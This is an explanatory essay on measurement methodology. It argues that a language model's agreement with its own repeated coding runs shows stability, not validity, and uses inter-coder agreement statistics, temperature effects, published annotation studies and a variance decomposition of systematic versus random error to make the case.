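# Why a language model's consistency with itself does not show that it codes texts as human coders intend

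## Human coders, language-model coders and the statistics of agreement

Content analysis is a family of research methods for turning texts into data. Researchers choose a set of categories, called codes, and write a codebook of rules for applying them. Readers, called coders, then assign a code to each newspaper article, speech, interview or online comment in a collection. The communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, quoted in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), describes the aim as "replicable and valid inferences from texts" to the contexts in which people use them. Much of the method exists because two careful people can read the same sentence and disagree about its function.

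Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do a good deal of this reading. Researchers use them because collections of news articles or party manifestos are often too large for people to code by hand. Researchers also often report that a model repeats its own codes more consistently than people repeat theirs. Whether this consistency shows that the model codes texts as the researchers meant is a separate question. Answering it requires knowing how coding works, what "as the researchers meant" could refer to, and what the usual agreement figures measure.

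### Coding by hand

Suppose a researcher wants to know how often people arguing online appeal to authority. "My cousin is a nurse and she says the vaccine is useless, so I'm not getting it" looks like a clear example. "The health ministry reported 400 new cases on Tuesday" also names an authority, but it seems clear that the writer isn't appealing to it. "The WHO recommends masks indoors" falls between the two, so the coders need a rule for it.

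Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues (2023) wrote such a rule for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in *News Categorization, Framing and Persuasion Techniques*, as one entry in a codebook of 23 persuasion techniques. Their "Appeal to Authority" covers any passage that gives weight to a claim by naming a person or organisation as its source. The authority need not be a good one. The examples cite an evolutionary biologist on evolution, but also Napoleon, and Serena Williams on foreign policy. The code also covers writers who cite themselves as the authority. It excludes ordinary sourcing, and applies only where the tone of the text shows that the writer is relying on the source's standing to justify the claim. Coders have to judge this from the text, because no list of words can settle it.

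Coders therefore train before they start. On this project they read the guidelines, coded a trial article containing exactly three examples of every technique, and then went over their mistakes as a group. Two coders then worked independently on each real document. Independence matters because coders who confer will agree even if the rules are unclear. Each week the organisers sent coders a report comparing their codes with those of others on the same documents, computed agreement for every pair, and held a meeting on the hard cases. Once both coders had finished a document, a more experienced coder, the curator, met with them and merged their work into a single version.

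Other teams follow a similar routine. In *Fine-grained Narrative Classification in Biased News Articles* (2025), nine coders and two moderators repeated a cycle of pilot coding and discussion, and began the main coding only after the coders' behaviour became stable.

### Coding with a language model

To use a model as a coder, a researcher gives it a prompt, a text that contains the codebook as instructions and the comment to be coded. Nakamura and colleagues replicated text-coding tasks from 14 political science studies using a template with seven parts: a role for the model, a definition of the topic, a description of the original paper and its data, a definition of the category, rules for clear and borderline cases, the wording of the labels, and an instruction to reason step by step. In the prompt for the running example, the researcher would define an appeal to authority, explain how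 it differs from sourcing, and tell the model to answer "yes" or "no".

The model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score *z* for every possible next token, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token using those probabilities. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls how random the draw is by making each token's probability proportional to exp(*z*/*T*). At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay as the model computed them. Lower temperatures make the most probable token even more probable. For example, if "yes" has a probability of 0.90 and "no" 0.10 at temperature 1, "yes" rises to about 0.99 at temperature 0.5. Near zero, the software almost always picks the most probable token.

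A run is one pass through the whole set of texts. In the simplest design, the researcher submits each text separately, so the model codes it without seeing the others, and a script records one code per text. If the codebook's categories can overlap, the model gives a separate yes or no for each category.

A language model receives only the prompt and takes no part in coders' discussions. Nakamura and colleagues therefore restricted their human coders in the same way. The three authors coded 100 texts from each study without training or discussion, because discussion could create shared readings that are not in the codebook and that a model could never see. This allows a fair comparison of people and models under the same written instructions, but, as they acknowledge, their human agreement figures probably understate what a trained team would reach.

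### What human coders intend

If conversation can add to a codebook, then "what the human coders intend" is more than what is written in the codebook. In political science, Adcock and Collier's *Measurement Validity* (2001) distinguishes four levels between an idea and a dataset. The top level is the background concept, which covers all the meanings that people attach to a term. Researchers choose among those meanings to form a systematized concept, a specific formulation that usually comes with an explicit definition. They use it to build indicators, which are procedures for scoring cases, and the indicators yield scores.

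In the running example, the background concept is everything people have meant by "appeal to authority", including the textbook fallacy of citing someone who is not an expert. Piskorski and colleagues systematized it as using an authority's weight to justify a claim, whether or not the authority is genuine. The indicator is the codebook together with the people or model applying it, and the scores are the resulting yes-or-no labels.

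Other teams choose to systematize the same background concept differently. *SemEval-2021 Task 6* (2021), a competition in detecting persuasion techniques in memes, used a narrower definition of appeal to authority, which requires that the writer offer no other supporting evidence. The comment "My cardiologist says to cut down on salt, and the trials she showed me say the same, so cut down" can count as an appeal to authority under the Joint Research Centre's entry, but not under the competition's definition, because it also cites trials. Neither team has made an error. Adcock and Collier advise keeping such disputes out of questions about measurement, because a score can be a good or bad measure only of a particular systematized concept. *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating generative AI systems, makes the same distinction between conceptual debates about what to measure and operational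 debates about whether the instrument measures it.

Even with the systematized concept settled, "what human coders intend" can still mean four things.

It can mean the concept that the researchers' theory is about. Researchers studying how arguments persuade need passages where the writer relies on someone else's standing, whether or not the codebook correctly identifies them.

It can mean the codebook's wording, as someone with no access to the authors would read it. Wording always leaves something open, for example how much a text must rely on the source's prestige for its tone to "indicate" it.

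What human coders intend can mean their trained practice, which can fall short of the codebook's wording as well as go beyond it. Stefanovitch and Piskorski (2023), in *Holistic Inter-Annotator Agreement and Corpus Coherence Estimation*, reviewed how about 40 coders had applied the Joint Research Centre's codebook to roughly 1,600 news articles in six languages. Some coders had relied on their own opinion of who counts as an authority, which the definition rules out. Others had gone by the names of the codes. For a group of techniques called "simplification", they asked whether the text was too simplistic, although the guidelines told them to look for particular patterns of bad logic. Media analysts used background knowledge that the guidelines forbade. The two researchers attribute most of the disagreement to coders not following the 60 pages of definitions, rather than to differences of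 taste.

Finally, it can mean the consensus, the single set of codes that remains after discussion and curation. Piskorski and colleagues cautiously describe the merged version as "what is considered ground truth". A consensus can remove individual coders' slips, but it can also preserve the view of whoever argued most persuasively.

From here on, the intended concept (or construct) is what the researchers want the codes to capture, as defined by their theory, codebook and coder training. The reference codes are the human codes that researchers compare with a model's, whether or not they are correct. These are often a consensus, so "the model agrees with humans" usually means that the model's codes match that consensus, the last of the four senses. This does not show how well the consensus captures the intended concept.

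### Measuring agreement

Reliability is the degree to which codes stay the same when the same coder or another repeats the coding. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the codes as measures of the intended concept. Researchers use the statistics below to compare the codes from two human coders, from a model and a panel, or from two runs of one model.

Percent agreement is the share of texts that receive the same code from both coders. It is a weak measure when one category is rare. Suppose coders A and B each read 100 comments and each find 10 appeals to authority. Both say yes to 5 comments, only A says yes to another 5, only B says yes to 5 more, and both say no to the remaining 85. They agree on 90 of the 100 comments, but a coder who said no to every comment without reading any would also agree with A on 90.

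Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how far the coders got beyond the agreement that their own habits would produce by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each coder answered at random but kept the same proportions of yes and no. In the example *p*ₒ is 0.90. A and B would both say yes by chance with probability 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, and both say no with probability 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, so *p*ₑ is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0, which the coder who says no to everything gets, means agreement no better than chance.

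Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the observed disagreement, and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected if all the codes, pooled across coders, were assigned to texts at random. With two coders and yes-or-no codes, alpha is close to kappa. Its advantage is that it can handle any number of coders, missing codes and ordered categories. By convention, researchers rely on data with an alpha of 0.80 or more and draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80. Much respectable coding scores lower. On the persuasion codebook, Stefanovitch and Piskorski found an alpha of 0.342 before curation and 0.588 between the two curators.

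Jaccard similarity, which some papers call intersection over union, ignores the texts that both coders left alone:

*J* = (texts both coders marked) / (texts at least one coder marked)

For A and B, that is 5 / 15, or 0.33. When a text can have several codes, the same formula compares the two sets of codes assigned to it.

A fifth statistic, Gwet's AC1, has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For yes-or-no codes it sets *p*ₑ at 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the average share of yeses. When yeses are rare, *p*ₑ is small, so AC1 stays high where kappa drops. The table gives all five statistics for A and B and for a second pair of coders, who also agree on 90 comments but each find 50 appeals, 45 of them in common.

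| Statistic | Each coder finds 10 appeals in 100 | Each coder finds 50 appeals in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.33 | 0.82 |

The same pattern appears in real data. The three coders in Nakamura and colleagues' replications looked for commercial issues, a rare topic, in interviews with retired American diplomats. They agreed on 90 percent of pairwise comparisons, and alpha was 0.37. For fiscal policy in World Bank loan conditions, they agreed slightly less often, on 88 percent, but alpha was 0.73. Appeals to authority are also rare in some collections. The coders in *Fine-grained Narrative Classification* found 39 in their articles on one news event and 11 on another, compared with 180 and 87 appeals to emotion, fear or prejudice.

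Rarity lowers kappa when percent agreement stays fixed, but raises it when the overlap among the marked items stays fixed. *FactAppeal* (2025), a dataset of news sentences marked word by word for factual claims and the sources they invoke, reports kappa and Jaccard, which measures that overlap, for the same two coders. At least one coder marked 986 words as belonging to a fact with an appeal to a source, and both marked 732 of them, for a Jaccard of 0.74 and a kappa of 0.70. For the words giving the time of an appeal, the counts were only 15 and 11. Jaccard was almost the same, 0.73, but kappa was 0.85. Fifteen words are too few to establish the pattern, but it follows from how kappa is calculated. So a low kappa on a rare code usually means that the coders really did mark different things.

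### Ninety-three percent agreement and a kappa of 0.34

*Large language models for thematic analysis in healthcare research* shows how much the choice of statistic matters. Hill, Dahil and colleagues (2026) took the transcript of one focus group, in which seven people with long-term health conditions discussed a proposed AI tool for physical activity, and drew up ten codes, such as "privacy and data concerns" and "care fragmentation". Each stretch of a participant's speech was marked true or false for every code, which required 1,240 decisions. A panel of three researchers produced the reference codes. Two other researchers, blind to the panel's answers, coded the transcript, as did ChatGPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and QualiGPT, an application built on ChatGPT. The models used the same coding rules as the people, ran at the default temperature of 1.0 and returned their codes in a fixed data format.

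| Compared with the panel | Three models, mean | Two blinded researchers, mean |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 93.5% | 92.7% |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Share of the panel's "true" codes found | 30% | 34% |

A paper could report near-perfect coding by quoting the top two rows, or something close to failure by quoting the next two. The panel assigned the average code to only 7.8 percent of the transcript, so a coder who answered "false" all 1,240 times would have matched the panel about 92 percent of the time, within two points of everyone in the study. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, which is roughly 90 percent at these frequencies, and the models achieved about a third of the remaining ten points. AC1 puts chance agreement at only about a tenth, so almost all the agreement that comes from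 answering "false" counts toward the coders' scores.

Hill and colleagues attribute the low kappa to the known effect of rare categories. That effect is real, but it cannot be the whole explanation. The last row of the table, which involves no chance correction, shows that models and people both missed about two thirds of what the panel had marked. Two panel members also reached a kappa of 0.931 on the same codes before they settled their differences, so rarity did not prevent them from agreeing. That figure is somewhat inflated, because one reviewed the other's coding instead of starting afresh, and both had helped to devise the codes after reading the transcript. Human and model coders who had only the written rules differed widely from the people who wrote them. Hill and colleagues say that their reference codes record a panel's consensus, not objective truth, so the gap alone cannot show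 who misread the transcript.

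## What agreement between repeated runs measures

A kappa or alpha computed from two runs of one model is reported in the same form as one computed from two people's codes, but it shows less because the same model produced both sets of codes.

### Stability, reproducibility and accuracy

In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide to a text-coding program's agreement statistics, Krippendorff distinguishes three kinds of evidence about reliability by the errors each can reveal.

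| Evidence | How researchers get it | Errors it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | One coder codes the same texts again | Inconsistency within a coder |
| Reproducibility | Different coders apply the same instructions independently | Inconsistency within a coder; differences in how coders read the texts or the instructions |
| Accuracy | Researchers compare the codes with a trusted standard | Inconsistency within a coder; differences between coders; systematic biases |

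Krippendorff ranks stability as the weakest evidence and accuracy as the strongest. But testing accuracy requires a trusted standard, which is rare, and a researcher who already had correct codes for a whole collection would have no reason to code it. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) therefore recommends testing reproducibility, which it calls arguably the strongest and most feasible kind of reliability to test.

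Agreement between a model's repeated runs is evidence that its coding is stable. Suppose a human coder thinks that "The health ministry reported 400 new cases on Tuesday" is an appeal to authority, and codes it that way in March and again in May. The two codings agree, but both rest on the same misreading of the codebook. A second coder who treats the sentence as ordinary sourcing would reveal the error, but a third reading by the first coder probably wouldn't.

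Rerunning a model is also an easier test of stability than asking a person to code again. After two months a person has forgotten most of the texts and may have come to think differently about the categories. A model's second run uses the same prompt and the same weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine its responses. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, compared the two on a small scale. One expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled each segment with one of seven functions, such as "disruption" or "return". The expert did this three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months, while three families of models did it ten times each in quick succession. The expert's labels agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.17 to 0.29, depending on the myth, and the models' at 0.50 to 0.85. The expert had invented the seven categories, so unfamiliarity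 with them can't explain the expert's low agreement. Shvets treats the two sets of figures as measures of different kinds of reliability, because timing accounts for part of the gap.

### Why a model usually repeats itself

If a model answers "yes" to a comment with probability *p*, two runs agree on that comment with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². The table gives this probability for three comments at different temperatures, calculated with the formula from the previous section.

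| Chance of "yes" at temperature 1 | Two runs agree, temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.2 | Temperature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 52% | 57% | 79% | 97% |
| 0.75 | 63% | 82% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 0.90 | 82% | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At temperature 1, two runs agree on the 60–40 comment barely more often than two coin tosses. At temperature 0.1 they agree 97 percent of the time, although the model's scores for "yes" and "no" are exactly what they were before. A researcher can therefore raise self-agreement with a setting that has nothing to do with the codebook. (When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, random draws enter at every word, so the table is only a rough guide.)

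Self-agreement can be high at any temperature if the model strongly favors one answer for most texts. This is common with rare codes, because the code clearly doesn't apply to most texts. *Who Writes the Codebook?* (2026), a study of category systems written by models, similarly counts a passage as an agreement when a model left it uncoded in both runs. Its reliability figures therefore have to be read alongside the share of material that each model coded.

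A temperature of zero should in theory make every run identical, but *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why it doesn't in practice. The main reason, in a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quotes, is that the load on a provider's servers varies. The servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch slightly alters the arithmetic. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes serving software that removes this variation and can return the same output every time, even above temperature zero, if each request has a fixed seed for the random draws. Perfect self-agreement is then a property of the software. A script that stores the model's replies and reuses them for repeated requests also produces perfect agreement, because its second run is a copy of the first.

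A self-agreement figure means little without the settings used to produce it. *A Repeated-Measurement Study for Cultural Analytics of English Song Lyrics* (2026) had five models code lyrics in repeated rounds without fixing the temperature or the seed. The study acknowledges that its figures therefore reflect the providers' default settings as well as the models.

*Reliable Decision Support with LLMs* (Megahed, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for testing such consistency. Researchers first calculate how many texts they need, treating each rerun as a rater. They then compare the runs of each model, compare the models with one another, and separately check the codes against outside standards. In the trial of the framework, 14 models read 1,350 financial news articles five times each at temperature zero and predicted whether each article would raise or lower the company's share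 price the next day. Twelve of the models gave the same answer in all five runs on 88 to 98 percent of the articles. The lowest figure was 76 percent. A version of Llama 3.2 small enough to run without a graphics card gave the same answer in all five runs on 96 percent of articles, compared with 92 percent for the far larger GPT-4o.

The models matched a news service's sentiment labels on 76 to 88 percent of articles. The service derives those labels from keywords in headlines and subtitles. Every model performed at chance when predicting how share prices moved. Megahed and colleagues attribute this to the task, which is reasonable because an article may contain no information about the next day's price. If so, the models gave the same answer five times to a question that could not be answered from the text.

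### Ten runs and ten coders

Hayes and Krippendorff require reliability data to come from different observers who work independently under the same instructions and who are common enough that another team could find similar ones. Krippendorff warns that agreement becomes deceptively high when researchers recruit coders among close acquaintances or train them in ways they don't document. Ten runs of one model are a more extreme case, because they all come from the same coder.

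The runs are independent only in the sense that, once the model, prompt and text are fixed, the answer in one run does not influence the next. More runs therefore give a better estimate of how often this model, with this prompt, outputs "yes" for this comment. They add no information about whether the comment is an appeal to authority, because anything the model gets wrong about the category affects every run.

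Two people can misunderstand a rule in many different ways. If they work separately and still agree on a hard case, something they share probably led them to the same answer, and the most obvious candidates are the text and the written rule. Their agreement is a reason to trust the codebook but not proof, because people can also share a misconception, like the coders on the Joint Research Centre's project who went by the names of the codes instead of the definitions. Two runs of a model have everything in common, so their agreement gives no reason to attribute the answer to the codebook rather than to the model's own tendencies.

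### The comparison with people

Researchers have compared a model's agreement with itself to agreement between human coders since at least the first months of ChatGPT. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) used 6,183 tweets and news articles, most of them about content moderation on social media. They gave the same codebook to trained political science students, crowd-workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. The tasks included judging a text's relevance, topic and stance. ChatGPT coded each text twice at temperature 1 and twice at 0.2, in a new chat every time.

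| Who agreed with whom | Average percent agreement | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Two crowd-workers | 56% | Reproducibility |
| Two trained students | 79% | Reproducibility |
| ChatGPT with itself, temperature 1 | 91% | Stability |
| ChatGPT with itself, temperature 0.2 | 97% | Stability |

Gilardi and colleagues called all four figures "intercoder agreement" and reported that ChatGPT's exceeded that of both groups of people on every task. The last column of the table, which is not from their paper, shows that this ranking is hard to interpret because only the human figures include the differences between two people's readings.

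"ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks" bases the claim in its title on accuracy, which is much stronger evidence than self-agreement. Accuracy was measured on the texts that both trained students had coded the same way, and on average ChatGPT beat the crowd-workers by about 25 percentage points. Agreement and accuracy were only moderately correlated, at 0.36. The paper recommends a low temperature because it seemed to raise consistency without reducing accuracy.

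Gilardi and colleagues found that ChatGPT judged the relevance of tweets from January 2023 correctly only 59 percent of the time, with two answers to choose from, even though it agreed with itself more often than the students agreed with each other. They traced the low accuracy to tweets about the suspension of particular users, which the model tended to misclassify because the prompt contained no examples of them.

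*LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026) still compares a model's agreement with itself to agreement between human coders. The model inferred from fans' written comments how they would rate an experience. Repeated runs correlated at 0.992 and matched exactly 87 percent of the time, which the paper calls exceptional by the standards of human coders, who typically reach a kappa of 0.60 to 0.75. It takes this as evidence that the model measures "something real and reproducible". But it also describes the gap between the model's ratings and the fans' own as "a systematic construct difference". If so, the runs consistently measured something other than the fans' ratings.

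### Whether stability suggests validity

Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2025) argue explicitly from stability to validity in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, a paper meant to make researchers more careful. They worried that codes might depend on trivial features of a prompt, and built software to check. For one of their two scores, a model codes up to 500 texts 30 times with the same prompt, and the software computes Krippendorff's alpha across the runs. They tried this on 12 coding tasks, mostly with GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 0.1, and the score was above 0.8 on most of them.

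In a table that compares this kind of stability with the reliability of human coders, Barrie and colleagues write, "High stability suggests the construct being measured is valid." They reason by analogy. Researchers have long treated agreement among human coders as a sign that a concept is well defined. Ambiguous instructions, unsuitable data or a vague concept can make a model's codes unstable, as they do with people, so these faults are less likely if the codes are stable. Barrie and colleagues add that the indication is "in no way definitive", that a stable model may be consistently wrong, and that they expect researchers to keep testing accuracy.

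How strongly stability suggests that a prompt captures the intended concept depends on how often prompts that miss the concept are stable too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all prompts capture the concept, and that 95 percent of those score above 0.8 for stability, but so do 85 percent of the others. A high score then raises the chance that a given prompt captures the concept from 50 percent to 53 percent, while a low score cuts it to 25 percent. At a temperature of 0.1, even a comment with a 60–40 split between two codes gets the same code in nearly every pair of runs, so high scores are common and are very weak evidence that a prompt captures the concept.

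The analogy with people is weak here because a model's quirks are reproducible. Hayes and Krippendorff ask whether data result from "irreproducible human idiosyncracies" or from properties of the texts on which others could agree. That contrast makes sense for human coders, because one person's quirks tend to disappear when someone else does the coding. One prompt that Barrie and colleagues tested told the model to label whether a senator's tweet contained populist language, without defining populism. High stability on that prompt would show that the model applies some notion of populism consistently, but political scientists disagree about what populism is, and the score would not show whose notion the model applied.

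According to the same table, high stability may also indicate that the model's biases have little effect on the codes. But a bias that works the same way in every run does not affect stability. The table also lists high stability as meaning that other models can reproduce the codes, but in *Who Writes the Codebook?*, average alpha was between 0.76 and 0.92 within models and only 0.66 to 0.72 between them.

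### Rewording the prompt

For their other score, Barrie and colleagues change the prompt. A paraphrasing program rewrites the instructions, cautiously at first and then more loosely, but leaves the part that specifies the form of the answer unchanged. The software then measures how well the resulting codes agree. On several tasks agreement fell quickly even with cautious rewrites, many of which kept the original meaning. On other tasks, some of the drop was unrelated to the concepts being coded, because the model wrote that a text was about the environment when it should have returned the number 40.

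Rewording the prompt can reveal codes that depend on one particular phrasing, which repeating the same prompt cannot do. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) present demonstrations in which choices such as the prompt's wording and the model used shifted results by 12 to 85 percentage points. They advise researchers to sample several prompts and models as well as repeated runs, and to report each source of variation.

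Barrie and colleagues treat agreement across paraphrases as the counterpart of agreement between different coders, but it is closer to one person's consistency when asked the same question in different words. If a model counts every mention of a health ministry as an appeal to authority, it may well do so under all ten versions of the instructions.

### When a model disagrees with itself

A model's repeated runs do not always agree closely. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three openly available models judge machine-written text, running each model three times with the same prompt at a temperature of 0.6. When the models picked the better of two chatbot conversations, alpha across the runs was only 0.27 to 0.56. The most consistent model gave the same verdict in all three runs on 61 percent of the cases.

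In another task, the models decided whether a summary was factually consistent with the article it summarised. Haldar and Hockenmaier compared these answers with human labels using balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on consistent and inconsistent summaries. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50 percent.

| Model | Alpha across three runs | Accuracy, single run | Accuracy, majority of three runs | Accuracy, random sampling off |
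|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

With random sampling off, a model gives the same label every time. Llama's self-agreement rose from poor to perfect, but its accuracy stayed about the same, not far above guessing. For each model, the change in accuracy was no larger than the usual spread between single runs, although Haldar and Hockenmaier describe it as a loss. Taking the majority label from three runs raised accuracy by one to two and a half points.

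The models in the table that agreed with themselves more were also more accurate, which is some evidence that stability and validity are linked. Three models are too few to establish this, and the more consistent ones were also newer. But self-agreement plausibly carries some information about accuracy when the temperature lets the runs differ, and turning sampling off removes that information.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and many newer ones are more consistent across runs. But in Shvets's study, which used models from the summer of 2026, the labels for some myths agreed across runs at a kappa of only about 0.5. That task was highly interpretive and provided only the category names as guidance.

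Low agreement between runs limits how accurate they can be on average, but high agreement does not show that they are accurate. Suppose every text has one correct code, yes or no, and two runs disagree on a share *d* of the texts. Exactly one run is right on each of those texts, so the average accuracy of the two runs must lie between *d*/2 and 1 − *d*/2. If they disagree on 20 percent of the texts, their average accuracy cannot exceed 90 percent, whatever the intended concept is. If they disagree on 3 percent, it could be anywhere from 1.5 to 98.5 percent.

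This is why stability is worth measuring first. It is also cheap to measure. Barrie and colleagues estimate that repeating all their tests would cost between 3 and 150 dollars, depending on the number of texts, and a 2 percent sample was enough to show the main trends for most datasets. If stability is poor, a team can avoid paying people to check codes that the next run would change. The texts that the runs code differently are also worth reading because they often point to a rule missing from the codebook, such as how to code "The WHO recommends masks indoors", but they won't include texts that the model misreads in the same way every time.

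## Why systematic error does not lower self-agreement

A misreading that recurs in every run is a systematic error. The JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines systematic error as the part of measurement error that "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner" across repeated measurements. Random error varies unpredictably. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) gives examples of both from coding by language models. The random draw of tokens causes random error, while a model that keeps misclassifying certain topics, or rates texts higher than people do, makes systematic errors.

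The JCGM defines random error relative to the average of infinitely many repeated measurements, and systematic error relative to the true value or a trusted standard. A researcher can therefore estimate a model's random error just by running it again, but needs outside information to learn anything about its systematic error.

### Splitting a score into three parts

Suppose a model rates comments from 0 to 10 for how heavily they rely on an authority. Its rating of a comment, *X*, is the sum of three parts:

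*X* = *C* + *B* + *E*

*C* is the rating the comment should get under the intended concept. *B* is this model's average rating over many runs with this prompt, minus *C*. If the model adds points for any mention of an official body, *B* is positive for "The health ministry reported 400 new cases on Tuesday". *E* is run noise, the part of the rating that changes from one run to the next.

Assume for simplicity that the three parts are uncorrelated across comments. Their variances, which measure how much each part differs from comment to comment, then add up:

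Var(*X*) = Var(*C*) + Var(*B*) + Var(*E*)

When the model rates the same comments again, *C* and *B* stay the same and only *E* changes. The two runs have Var(*C*) + Var(*B*) in common, so the correlation between them is

self-agreement = (Var(*C*) + Var(*B*)) / Var(*X*)

The ratings and the intended concept have only Var(*C*) in common. Dividing that by the standard deviations of both gives

correlation with the concept = Var(*C*) / √(Var(*C*) × Var(*X*)) = √(Var(*C*) / Var(*X*))

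Var(*B*) raises self-agreement just as Var(*C*) does, but it lowers the correlation with the concept. Suppose the concept accounts for 0.30 of the total variance, the stable deviation for 0.68 and run noise for 0.02. Two runs then correlate at 0.98, but the ratings correlate with the concept at √0.30, or about 0.55. If the concept accounted for 0.68 and the stable deviation for 0.30, self-agreement would still be 0.98, but the correlation with the concept would be 0.82.

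Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, illustrates a reliable but inaccurate instrument with a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. This is a mild case because the error is constant. It has no variance, so it drops out of both formulas, and the thermometer still ranks the days correctly from cold to hot. A thermometer that reads high only in direct sunlight is closer to *B*, because its error varies between readings but recurs under the same conditions.

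Test theory in psychology misleadingly calls the stable part of a score, *C* + *B*, the "true score". The Personality Project's *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* explains it with students who flip a coin before giving their age, then add a year for heads or subtract one for tails. The average of ten such answers is close to the student's real age. But if a student also subtracts two years every time, the average approaches a figure two years too low, and that figure is the student's "true score". The chapter warns that the definition fails to produce "Platonic Truth" when errors are biased in one direction. A reliability of 0.98 means that 98 percent of the variation in scores is stable, but stable variation can include systematic error.

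### What repeated runs leave undetermined

More runs give a better estimate of Var(*E*) and of the sum Var(*C*) + Var(*B*), but they do not show how much of that sum comes from each term. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two OpenAI models repeatedly scored answers to 29 questions. Differences between questions accounted for 55.3 percent of the variance in the scores, and differences between repeated scores for the same question accounted for the other 44.7 percent. The paper describes the larger share as "genuine quality differences between the evaluated responses", but the calculation shows only that the differences between questions are stable. If both models gave longer answers higher scores regardless of quality, the effect of length would be part of the 55.3 percent.

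Survey researchers have the same problem, because people may answer a badly designed question in the same distorted way each time. Saris (2009), in *The MTMM approach to coping with measurement errors in survey research*, defines the quality of a question as the product of two squared correlations. The first, reliability, is between the answers and their stable part. The second, which he calls validity, is between the stable part and the concept. In the example above, reliability is 0.98 and validity is 0.31, so quality is 0.30. To estimate validity, researchers have to vary the method of measurement as well as repeat the measurement. The classic survey design asks about each of three topics on three different response scales.

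Whether an error belongs to *B* or *E* depends on what the researcher holds fixed. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) therefore treats the prompt, the temperature and the model as separate sources of error. An error caused by a prompt's wording is part of *B* if the researcher uses only that prompt, but part of *E* if the researcher uses twenty prompts, because the error then varies from prompt to prompt.

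In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) wrote 20 versions of an instruction to sort questions by the type of answer they ask for, all meant to say the same thing. GPT-4o mini used each version at temperature zero to sort 500 questions, and its accuracy ranged from 55 to 81 percent. A researcher who happened to choose the worst version and reran it would probably have seen almost perfect self-agreement.

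### The limit that reliability places on validity

Var(*C*) cannot be larger than Var(*C*) + Var(*B*), so the two formulas together give an upper limit:

correlation with the concept ≤ √(self-agreement)

If two runs correlate at only 0.49, the ratings cannot correlate with the intended concept at more than 0.70. The limit also holds when *B* and *C* are correlated, as long as the run noise is unrelated to the concept, because then only the stable part of the ratings can correlate with the concept.

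As with the accuracy of yes-or-no codes, self-agreement sets an upper limit on the correlation with the concept but no lower limit, because *C* and *B* can divide the stable variance in any proportion. In this model, a self-agreement of 0.98 is compatible with any correlation from 0 to 0.99.

If a model already agrees closely with itself, making it more consistent therefore helps little. Raising self-agreement from 0.90 to 0.98 moves the upper limit on the ratings' correlation with the concept from 0.95 to 0.99. If the actual correlation is 0.55, inconsistency is not the main reason it is low.

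### What averaging and voting can repair

Researchers often run a model several times and combine the results. Averaging *k* runs divides the variance of the noise by *k* and leaves the other two parts as they were:

correlation with the concept = √(Var(*C*) / (Var(*C*) + Var(*B*) + Var(*E*)/*k*))

The table applies this to the model above and to an invented second model with much more noise and a smaller stable deviation. In both, the concept accounts for 0.30 of the variance in a single run.

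| | Consistent model (*B* 0.68, *E* 0.02) | Noisy model (*B* 0.10, *E* 0.60) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-agreement, single runs | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Correlation with the concept, single run | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Correlation with the concept, average of 10 runs | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Highest correlation that averaging can reach | 0.55 | 0.87 |

Anyone who can afford ten runs should prefer the noisy model, although its self-agreement looks hopeless. It has errors that averaging can remove.

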